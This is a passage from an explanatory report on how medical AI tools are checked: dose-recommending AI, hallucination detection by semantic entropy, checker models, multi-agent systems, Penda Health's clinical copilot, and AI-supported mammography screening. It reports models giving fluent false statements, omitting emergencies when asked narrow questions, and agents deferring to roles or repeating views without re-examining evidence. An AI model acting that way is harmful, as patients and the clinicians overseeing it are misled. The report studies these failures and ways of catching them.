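However, the dose one doctor would have ordered can differ from the dose most doctors order. In the simulated ward, doctors chose widely different doses for the same patient before they saw any advice. An AI that always recommended the most common dose could therefore correct a doctor who chose an unusual dose without ever triggering a flag. Komorowski and colleagues partly rely on this when they say that the AI Clinician could reduce variation by choosing among doses that doctors often give. But they also argue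 that AI may discover new or infrequent treatment patterns, which are the ones a detector would flag.

Doctors can also reject some doses without outcome data. They know enough about the heart and blood vessels to refuse a large increase in vasopressors for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. Moderate departures from the usual dose are the hardest to judge because they could plausibly help or harm.

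### Hard limits, review and trials

A hard limit blocks a dose whatever its expected value. The four hazards could serve as limits, with an override for cases such as brain bleeds. They would rarely block the AI Clinician's main departure from practice, recommending low doses of vasopressors for more patients, because most of its vasopressor doses were below 0.22 micrograms per kilogram per minute and the hazardous level starts at 0.65. But only about 2% of the AI's doses met any of the four definitions, so nearly all moderate mistakes would get through.

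A hospital could instead ask a doctor to review every AI dose that differs from the treating doctor's choice. In the 2018 test data, doctors' fluid doses were close to the AI's only about 36% of the time. For 20 patients with sepsis, the AI would make 120 recommendations a day, and about 77 would differ from the doctor's choice of fluid dose. Doctors in the simulation took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient, so reviewing all 77 would take about seven hours. Reviewing only doses that doctors had given to at most 5% of similar patients might halve the work, but the reviewer has the least evidence about those doses. Review is likely to catch some serious errors, but it can't establish that an unfamiliar dose is better.

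A randomised trial can do that, by giving the usual dose to some patients and the AI's to others. If the AI often recommends starting low-dose vasopressors earlier, researchers can test that change without testing the whole system. Komorowski and colleagues cite a randomised trial, published after the AI Clinician, in which earlier vasopressors improved the control of shock. This result supports starting vasopressors earlier in general, but not the AI's choice of dose for any particular patient.

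Trials are slow and need many patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 17%, researchers would need about 2,600 patients in each group. They could not do this separately for 750 states, so they would have to test only departures that are common, plausible and likely to matter. They could also compare care with and without the whole system, but a good average result could still hide a few harmful recommendations.

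In 2023, Nagendran and colleagues wrote that a prospective evaluation of the AI Clinician was under way. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review from May 2026, found that most evidence on using AI to individualise fluid treatment was still retrospective. It concludes that decision support is appropriate at this stage, but that stronger evidence is needed before any system treats patients without supervision.

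## Language models: fluent answers and missing findings

The AI Clinician chose among 25 dose combinations, so researchers could count how often doctors had chosen each one. A language model can word the same advice in thousands of ways, so a rare wording isn't a sign that the advice is wrong.

Common wording doesn't make a statement correct. Language models write by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or part of a word. "No known drug allergies" is a common phrase in medical notes, so a model can easily produce it for a patient who is allergic to penicillin, and it will read as smoothly as it would in a correct note. According to *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a common explanation for such errors is that training rewards fluent answers instead of teaching models to withhold an answer when they lack the knowledge.

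Omissions in a summary are harder to catch than false statements. A doctor who doubts a statement can check it against the record, but nothing in the summary shows that something is missing. If a summary of a 200-page record leaves out an allergy, the doctor can find out only by reading the record, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool in daily use at clinics that the company Penda Health runs in Nairobi. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes. In three cases that staff reported as safety incidents, the tool failed to suggest a safer alternative. One case involved the misdiagnosis of a peptic ulcer in a child, another involved a drug that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy, and the third involved a positive test for a stomach bacterium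 that the clinician had missed. Penda learned of these cases because staff reported them, so there may have been many more.

Few studies measure such errors directly. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* reviewed 21 sources on hallucinations, a common term for false or unsupported statements by language models, and only five were empirical.

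### Asking the same question ten times

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) introduced semantic entropy, a method for detecting wrong answers that change arbitrarily when a model answers the same question again. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

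The method works as follows:

1. A program asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model chooses its words.
2. It compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. "The scan shows a bleed" and "there is bleeding on the scan" go together.
3. It calculates the share of answers in each group, p.
4. It calculates the entropy of these shares, H. If H is above a threshold, the program flags the answer or withholds it.

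The formula is

H = −(sum, over all groups, of p × ln p)

Suppose a doctor asks for the likeliest cause of a patient's chest pain. Six of ten answers name a heart attack, three a blood clot in the lungs and one a strained muscle. Then

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, 2.30 nats.

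Now suppose that all ten answers name a heart attack, but the patient has a clot. The answers form one group with a share of 1, so the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. This is a silent failure, because the answer is wrong and the detector gives it the best possible score. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help with consistent errors, such as those a model has learned from mistakes in its training data.

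The program can also group answers incorrectly. "A subdural bleed" implies "a bleed inside the skull", but not the other way round, so the program would put them in different groups and might flag a correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues found the same problem with dates when some answers gave only the year and others the exact day.

The method was tested on 30 combinations of models and question sets, including trivia, life sciences and mathematics. It separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on the exact wording. The models tested were much weaker than current ones.

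A simpler approach is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be true. In one version, the program shows the model its answer alongside some alternatives and measures the probability it assigns to "True" as the next word. This had an AUROC of 0.70. It seemed to improve with larger models, so it may work better now. A hospital would have to test that on its own questions.

For longer texts, the researchers used a program to split biographies written by GPT-4 into single claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and ask the model each question three more times. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. A discharge letter with 40 claims would need at least 120 extra answers. The program would check only the claims in the letter, so it could not detect a missing allergy.

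### Withholding answers about scans

A system abstains when it withholds a doubtful answer, which is called deferral if it also passes the question to a human. In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) tested abstention on 706 questions about medical images. They asked GPT-4o and the newer GPT-4.1 each question 15 times and withheld the answer if the entropy was above 0.3. They used base-10 logarithms, so the chest-pain example would have an entropy of 0.39 instead of 0.90, and the system would have withheld that answer.

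The counts of withheld answers in the table follow from the published percentages.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 706 questions | 51.7% | 54.8% |
| Questions still answered | 334 | 499 |
| Accuracy on those questions | 76.3% | 68.3% |
| Wrong answers withheld | 262 of 341 (77%) | 161 of 319 (50%) |
| Right answers withheld | 110 of 365 (30%) | 46 of 387 (12%) |

The paper gives GPT-4.1's accuracy after filtering as 63.8%, but this is probably an error, because its results for the two sets of questions combine to 68.3%.

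GPT-4.1 made slightly fewer mistakes than GPT-4o but repeated them more consistently, so the filter caught a smaller share. If this holds for other models, semantic entropy will become less useful as their answers become more consistent. The threshold was also loose enough to accept an answer even if the 15 samples split nine to six between two diagnoses.

The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the filter mostly removed the hardest type of question. The larger set had 500 questions, divided equally among scan type, image plane, organ and abnormality. GPT-4o answered only 13.6% of the abnormality questions correctly, and the filter withheld 114 of those 125. This left mostly questions that radiologists rarely need help with, such as whether an image is a CT scan of the chest. Overall accuracy rose from 59% to 79%, but about two-thirds of that increase came from answering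 fewer abnormality questions.

Of GPT-4.1's answers to abnormality questions, 31 passed the semantic entropy filter, but only three were correct. The 28 wrong answers were consistent enough to look reliable. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* calls semantic entropy "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows", but on these questions it would have let through about nine wrong answers for every right one.

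### A narrow question and a missing emergency

Repeated sampling can't detect an omission that occurs every time. If a doctor asks about a lung nodule and ten answers all describe the nodule correctly but omit a collapsed lung, the answers agree with one another, so the entropy is zero.

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) measured how often this kind of omission happens. Shin wrote a program that combined eight descriptions of a nodule with eight dangerous findings, such as a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air presses on the heart and lungs. He gave each of the 64 resulting descriptions to four models with three different instructions. The table shows how often the models reported the dangerous finding.

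| Model | "Report all clinically significant findings" | "Provide a detailed work-up of the nodule" | "Report only the nodule" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 100% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | about 100% | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 100% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 100% | 53% | 0% |

The omissions in the last column can fairly be attributed to the instruction, which told the models not to mention anything else. But the request for a detailed work-up didn't forbid other findings, and a radiologist who received it would be expected to mention a tension pneumothorax. The two OpenAI models completed the work-up in about 90% of cases, so a test that scored only the work-up would have rated them highly.

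Newer models varied just as much. On 24 of the scenarios, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the dangerous finding at most 9% of the time when the instruction was narrow, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reported it 83% to 96% of the time. GPT-5 never reported it, though it gave only nine usable answers to the work-up request.

Shin then tested a second model as a checker. GPT-4o mini wrote 24 nodule reports, all of which left out the dangerous finding. Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 each report with the original description and asked it to flag any critical omission. It caught all 24 omissions. On 24 descriptions with no dangerous finding, it raised three false alerts but did not invent an emergency in any of them.

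A checker that found 24 out of 24 omissions could still miss up to about 14% of omissions in the long run. If 100 of 10,000 hospital reports omitted an emergency, a checker that flagged all 100 and 12.5% of the rest would raise about 1,340 flags, of which 7.5% would be right.

The task was also easier than checking a real scan because the artificial descriptions stated the dangerous finding in words. If an AI had written the description from an image and left out the pneumothorax, a checker that read only the description would have missed it too. The study also used language models to judge the answers.

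The wording of the second request may matter more than the choice of model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed about half of the dangerous findings when asked only for a work-up of the nodule, while GPT-4o mini reported nearly all of them when asked an open question. A hospital might catch many omissions by asking the same model again with a broader question, although Shin didn't test this as a way to check reports.

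### Agents that agree without checking

Some developers build multi-agent systems, in which several copies of a language model play different roles, such as radiologist and surgeon, and discuss a case before giving a joint answer. These agents see one another's answers, unlike the networks in an ensemble of image models, whose disagreements can reveal errors.

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, audited six such systems. They ran each system on 100 questions from each of six medical datasets, using four language models per dataset, for a total of 14,400 cases. All the agents within a system used the same model. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the discussions and looked for ten kinds of failure.

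In 98% of cases, at least one agent repeated earlier views instead of re-examining the evidence. Those views may be right, but repeating them adds almost no evidence. In 29% of cases, the system accepted an answer because of an agent's role without checking it against the case. In 5%, an agent gave the correct answer and the majority overruled it. For example, one agent recognised that the fluid-filled spaces in a patient's brain were enlarged, but two others considered them normal and the system adopted their answer.

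An early misreading could also spread. In one case, an agent chose the right answer but mistook a label in a picture of a tissue specimen for a surgical clamp. Other agents built on this description, and the group unanimously chose a wrong answer.

The share of cases with undue deference to a role rose from 35% the first time a system combined the agents' views to 69% the third time. Longer discussions may have caused some of this increase. But most of these systems continue only when the agents haven't agreed, so later rounds probably contain harder cases.

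The percentages are approximate because the auditor made mistakes. Medical experts rejected 48 of the 200 reported failures they checked. The test cases were also multiple-choice questions, not live patients. Still, the multi-agent systems often did no better than a single model, and many did worse when the single model was strong.

If a hospital uses a second model as a checker, these results favour giving it the original record and having it list the important findings before it receives the first model's answer. A checker that receives only the first model's summary cannot detect what the summary left out. The hospital can then compare the checker's list with the first model's answer and send disagreements to a person. Using a different model as the checker may help, although the two can share blind spots, as image models can.

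### The Penda Health study: a machine that checks the clinician

At Penda Health, clinicians make the diagnosis and choose the treatment, while AI Consult uses GPT-4o to check their notes in the background. Unlike an AI that renews prescriptions itself, AI Consult can't change the treatment.

The tool runs whenever a clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the list of drugs. A green tick means it found no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the clinician can choose to read. Red produces a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician can reject its advice. The green tick also shows that the tool has run. Without it, clinicians couldn't tell a good result from a slow or broken system, the problem that hid the failed thyroid alert in Boston for years.

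Penda ran the study with OpenAI from January to April 2025. OpenAI funded it, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the results. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. The tool showed its output to 57 of the 106 clinicians. For the other 49, it ran in shadow mode, recording warnings without showing them.

At the start, the first check was red for at least one part of the record in about 45% of visits. By the end, this fell to 35% among clinicians who saw the warnings but stayed at 45% to 50% among the others. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes.

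In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits ended with at least one unresolved red warning, both among clinicians with the tool and among those without it, who could not see the warnings. Some clinicians with the tool may never have seen them either, because the system was slow and pop-ups did not appear reliably. Penda fixed these problems, coached clinicians and showed them how their rate of unresolved warnings compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

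Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. The table shows how often they found an error for each final colour the tool gave that part of the visit. The table includes visits in shadow mode.

| Final colour | Errors in history | Errors in tests ordered | Errors in diagnosis | Errors in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33% | 29% | 46% | 68% |
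| Yellow | 23% | 33% | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 15% | 31% | 21% | 34% |

Red warnings about treatment had a flag precision of 68%, which is high partly because errors were common. The published results imply that physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, so a random flag would have been right about half the time. The colours did not predict errors in ordering tests. The most worrying figure is the 34% for green, because a clinician could easily take the tick to mean that the treatment was right. However, the physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29).

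Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Some of this difference may reflect better notes rather than better care. The physicians saw only the records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end. A clinician could also sometimes clear a red warning by adding an explanation without changing the treatment.

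The safety reports include two deaths that followed warnings from the tool. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after a visit in which the tool produced several red warnings in shadow mode, where the clinician did not see them. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had recommended giving oxygen. The clinician had access to the tool, but this happened during the early weeks, and it is unclear whether the warnings appeared on the screen.

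*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial that tested whether the tool helped patients. The research team included people from Penda, the University of Birmingham and a Kenyan research programme. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow it was justified in only 284 cases.

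Michigan Public (2026) quotes a clinician, Njeri, who credits the tool with prompting her to refer a child who may now need surgery. "That child would have just gone home," she says. The trial did not confirm a benefit for patients overall. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians didn't. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

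## Breast screening: dividing the work and testing the reviewers

Some German breast-screening centres use an AI that sorts mammograms (X-rays of the breast) before anyone reads them and, like Penda's AI Consult, checks clinicians' work. Sorting is attractive because radiologists read hundreds of mammograms a week, and only about six women in every 1,000 turn out to have cancer.

In the German programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the centre recalls the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound scan.

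### Three bands

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, a study of the commercial system Vara MG. Vara MG scores each examination from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious). It tags about 60% of examinations as normal, using a model its developers tuned to miss very few cancers. It picks out the most suspicious 1.5% using another model, which they tuned to raise few false alarms. The other 38% or so get no label.

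Suppose a woman's mammograms show nothing unusual, and a "normal" tag appears in the radiologist's worklist before the radiologist opens the images. The radiologist still reads them, typically in 16 seconds, and can send them to the consensus conference.

If the images show a faint shadow in dense tissue, the AI may be unable to place them confidently in either group. The radiologist then sees no tag and gets no warning, whatever they decide. The reading typically takes 30 seconds and is much the same as without AI, although the missing tag is a hint that the scan isn't clearly normal.

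If the images show a small mass with spiky edges, the score may be above the upper threshold. The radiologist doesn't learn this at first. A warning called the safety net appears only if the radiologist marks the scan as clear. It shows the suspicious area, and the radiologist has to change or confirm the decision. These examinations typically take 99 seconds.

The safety net flags the radiologist's output, not the AI's, so it can catch a cancer that the AI found and the radiologist overlooked. If the AI tags a cancer as normal, only the radiologists can catch the mistake.

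### What PRAIM found

Between July 2021 and February 2023, 12 centres screened 463,094 women, and the analysis covers 461,818 of them. At least one radiologist used the AI for 260,739 women, and neither radiologist used it for the other 201,079. The table shows the results adjusted for differences between the two groups.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.7 | 5.7 |
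| Women recalled per 1,000 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalls that found cancer | 17.9% | 14.9% |
| Share of biopsies that found cancer | 64.5% | 59.2% |

The detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), while the small difference in recalls could be due to chance. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these would never have become dangerous, so finding them can lead to unnecessary treatment. The rate for invasive cancers was 5.2 per 1,000 with AI and 4.8 without it, a difference that could also be due to chance.

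In the AI group, 3,959 scans scored above the upper threshold. The warning appeared for only 2,233 of them, because the radiologist had already marked the others as suspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 warnings (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. That is one cancer for every 11 warnings, and 12% of all the cancers found in the AI group.

Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This may be slightly too strong, because for 59% of the women in the AI group only one of the two radiologists used the AI, and the other might have marked the scan anyway. On the other hand, nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were right, which the researchers plan to find out by following the women for two to three years.

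The AI tagged 154,891 scans in this group as normal. Radiologists recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers, about one for every 7,700 tagged scans. This count is a minimum, because it excludes any cancers that the AI and both radiologists missed.

In the group without AI, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the AI had scored as normal, nearly twice the rate in the AI group. Radiologists in the AI group don't seem to have dismissed the scans tagged as normal, since they recalled 1.2% of these women, compared with 1.1% in the other group. The tag might still have made them less careful, but with so few cancers, the difference in detection could also be due to chance.

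### Radiologists who chose when to use the AI

Radiologists in PRAIM decided for each scan whether to use the AI. Some used the AI viewer to read the scans tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because that software could enlarge all four images together. This moved difficult scans, and therefore cancers, into the group without AI. The researchers learned of this during the study and had to change their analysis plan.

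They gave each scan a weight based on e, the probability that this pair of radiologists would use the AI for a scan with this tag:

weight of a scan read with AI = 1 − e

weight of a scan read without AI = e

Suppose a pair reads 90 of 100 normal-tagged scans with AI. Each of those 90 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the other ten gets 0.9, so each group counts as nine scans. A pair that always uses the AI gets zero weight, because it has no readings without AI for comparison.

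Before weighting, the detection rate was only about 8% higher with AI, and the recall rate was 16% higher instead of slightly lower. The weights correct only for who read the scan and whether it had a normal tag. If a radiologist opened an untagged scan in the AI viewer, noticed a lump and switched software, the cancer would still be counted in the wrong group.

As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI. This analysis should show no effect, and it found a reassuringly small difference of 0.8%. But the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a bias of several percent is possible, although only a larger one would explain the whole gain. At least one author is affiliated with Vara, which sells the system.

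### The randomised evidence

The silent failures of screening are interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear result and the next screening round. PRAIM's published results don't include them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted them in MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

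MASAI divided the work differently from PRAIM. The AI sent higher-risk scans to two radiologists and the others to one, and it helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (roughly 82 cases) and 1.76 without (roughly 93). The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore met its goal of showing that the interval cancer rate with AI-supported screening was no more than 20% higher, but it didn't establish that AI prevents interval cancers.

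Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and 98.5% of healthy women got a clear result in both groups. The AI and the radiologists together still missed nearly a fifth of cancers. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports a 44% reduction in reading work and describes MASAI as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results. According to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*, the researchers caution that the trial used one type of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists.

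Other studies suggest that a hospital shouldn't count on a gain as large as PRAIM's. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined 13 studies covering 1.03 million screens and found almost the same detection rate with AI as with two radiologists (a ratio of 1.01). Some of those studies used stored scans, which can understate the benefit because women whom only the AI flagged were not recalled, and whether they had cancer may be unknown.

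The effect of having no radiologist read the normal scans is also hard to predict. The PRAIM researchers estimated that this would cut recalls by 15% while keeping most of the gain in detection, assuming that radiologists read all the other scans exactly as before. France's Institut national du cancer (2026) summarises a trial that left low-risk scans unread. The radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and detection rose by 15.2%, but recalls rose by 14.8%.

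### Learning whose reading to follow

Vara's developers set the thresholds from the AI's performance on past scans. A hospital can also take into account how well its radiologists do on the same scans. One method for this is learned deferral, and the best-known example in breast screening is CoDoC, which Google researchers presented in 2023. It uses the AI's score, the radiologists' opinion and the outcome from each past case. For each range of scores, it works out whether the AI or the radiologists made less serious mistakes, then follows whichever did better.

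In simplified form, the rule is

cost = false alarms + w × missed cancers

follow the radiologists if their cost in this score range is lower than the AI's

where w is the number of false alarms that the hospital considers as bad as one missed cancer. The table applies the rule to 10,000 invented scans, with w set to 20.

| AI score | Scans | Cancers | AI's reading | AI: false alarms / missed | AI's cost | Radiologists: false alarms / missed | Radiologists' cost |
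|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 6,000 | 1 | Normal | 0 / 1 | 20 | 90 / 0 | 90 |
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 3,850 | 20 | Normal | 0 / 20 | 400 | 200 / 5 | 300 |
| Above 0.9 | 150 | 40 | Cancer | 110 / 0 | 110 | 40 / 10 | 240 |

The rule follows the AI at both ends of the AI's score range and the radiologists in the middle, so the radiologists would read only 3,850 of the 10,000 scans. It would produce 310 false alarms and miss 6 cancers. The radiologists alone would produce 330 false alarms and miss 15 cancers, while the AI alone would produce only 110 false alarms but miss 21 cancers.

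The result depends heavily on w. If the hospital set it to 10, the AI's cost in the middle range would fall to 200 and the radiologists' to 250. Under the rule, the hospital would then follow the AI in every range and miss 15 more cancers.

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, tested CoDoC on stored mammograms from a British screening programme. Compared with two radiologists and an arbitrator (who decides when they disagree), it produced 25% fewer false positives with the same rate of missed cancers, and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. According to *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), CoDoC also reduced false positives and human reads in tuberculosis diagnosis. Google DeepMind (2023) describes the settings as hypothetical. No radiologist was working with CoDoC, so the results don't show how radiologists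 would read if they knew they were getting only the scans that were difficult for the AI.

Dividing the work doesn't always beat using the AI alone. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) modelled a similar division with data from a mammography study in which the AI was much more accurate than the radiologists. Every combination did better than the radiologists alone but worse than the AI alone. In the invented example, the combination beats the AI alone because the radiologists are better than the AI in the middle range.

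### When the rule goes out of date

The hospital has to refit the rule when its radiologists change. Suppose a new team raises 40 false alarms above 0.9, as before, but misses only two cancers instead of ten. Its weighted error total in that range is 80, lower than the AI's 110, so the hospital should now follow the radiologists there.

A change in the patients can have the same effect. If a centre starts to screen women at higher risk, six cancers might score below 0.3, and the radiologists would find five of them. The AI's cost would rise to 120, compared with 110 for the radiologists. A centre that kept the old rule would miss all six cancers, and its staff would see no difference on the screen.

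*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a similar adjustment to Google's mammography AI. Researchers first tested it on 115,973 stored mammograms from five NHS screening services, then ran it on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The live data differed enough from the stored data that they had to recalibrate the threshold.

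Refitting the rule gets harder once it is in use. If nobody reads the scans below 0.3, the hospital no longer knows how well its radiologists would do on them, so it would have to keep sending the radiologists a large random sample of those scans.

### Do radiologists notice when the AI is wrong?

All of these designs rely on radiologists to correct the AI's mistakes on at least some scans. Dratsch and colleagues tested whether radiologists do this in a 2023 experiment with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, and saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

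| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misrated most mammograms when the AI's suggestion was wrong. All three groups also gave the wrong rating for about a fifth of the mammograms with a correct suggestion, so they weren't simply copying the AI.

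Ordinary accuracy figures could easily hide this. If an AI were wrong on 5% of scans, the inexperienced radiologists would be right on 76.7% of all scans, only three percentage points below their accuracy with a perfect AI. A hospital has to look separately at the scans the AI got wrong.

The experiment may exaggerate the harm to patients. A wrong rating doesn't always change what happens to the patient next. For example, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a later simulation, treats the two lowest BI-RADS categories as equivalent because both mean that the finding is benign. The radiologists also had no real patients to worry about. But 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, which gave the radiologists many more chances to become suspicious than a good AI would.

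*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a more recent experiment, found a similar pattern with false alarms. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries of the brain, on 20 scans. Inexperienced readers rated scans as unremarkable 63.3% of the time without AI, but only 23.3% of the time when the AI falsely marked an aneurysm. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced ones. Each percentage is based on only 30 ratings, so this is weak evidence that experience gives full protection. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment had no such protection.

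Warning people that an AI is unreliable doesn't seem to be enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after being warned. The intensive-care doctors who rejected most of the AI Clinician's unsafe doses had an easier task, because those doses were extreme.

### Reading first, hiding the answer and planting errors

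A radiologist who reads a scan before seeing the AI's answer has to form their own opinion. PRAIM's safety net works this way, and the radiologists rejected 52% of its warnings, so they didn't accept them automatically. But the "normal" tag appears before the reading. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that automation bias may even help here, because radiologists may be less likely to recall a healthy woman whose scan has the tag. The same bias would also make them more likely to overlook a cancer that the AI had missed.

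Having radiologists read a mammogram before they see the AI's output doesn't remove the bias either. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms alone and then again with AI. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. But reading first leaves a record of the original opinion, so a hospital can count how often radiologists changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's output.

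A hospital can also hide the AI's result from radiologists while they read the scans. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the scan went to the consensus conference even if both radiologists had judged it normal. According to Eisemann and colleagues, the study found that the AI and one radiologist together detected 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls.

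Hiding the AI's answer keeps it from influencing the first readings, but someone still has to decide what to do when only the AI flags a scan. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* examined this step with stored scans from 50,000 women at two NHS centres. Twenty-two readers arbitrated 8,732 cases. They overruled many of the AI's false alarms, which improved specificity, but they also overruled it for some women whose cancer appeared later. Those mistakes were the opposite of automation bias, and hiding the AI's answer for longer would not have prevented them.

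A large randomised trial may show more about when to reveal the answer. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported its launch in November 2026. According to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's registry entry, about 30 centres will screen 660,000 women with one of three methods:

- Two experts read the scan without AI.
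- One expert reads the scan, and the AI then looks for cancers the expert may have missed.
- The AI rates the scan as low or high risk, and then one expert reads it if the risk is low or two if it is high. The experts can see the rating.

The trial will measure how readers behave as well as how many cancers they find. But the two AI methods also differ in how many people read each scan, so a difference in their results won't necessarily be due to automation bias. The trial runs until July 2029.

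Planting known errors is the most direct way to measure whether reviewers catch mistakes. Real mistakes are too rare to measure this with. At the rate in PRAIM, a radiologist would have to read about 7,700 scans tagged as normal to see one cancer that radiologists found, and the cancers they all missed would not be known until later.

A hospital could take 50 past scans with confirmed cancers, give them a false "normal" tag and mix them into the worklist. If the radiologists marked 30 of them as suspicious, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 72%. The hospital should also show other radiologists the same scans without the tag. If they caught 40, the tag would probably be part of the problem, but if they also caught 30, the cancers would just be hard to see.

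The mammography and aneurysm experiments planted errors in much this way to measure the bias, but they did not test whether regular planted errors make radiologists more careful. A radiologist who often sees planted cancers might also recall more healthy women, so a hospital that tried this would need to track its recall rate.

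## Prescription renewals in Utah: ending human review in stages

In the German screening study, radiologists read every mammogram, including those the AI had tagged as normal. Utah is testing an AI that renews prescriptions, and the plan is to reduce doctors' review in stages until the AI approves most renewals by itself. Doctronic, the company behind it, already offers free medical chats with an AI and paid video visits with doctors. It charges patients $4 per renewal, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

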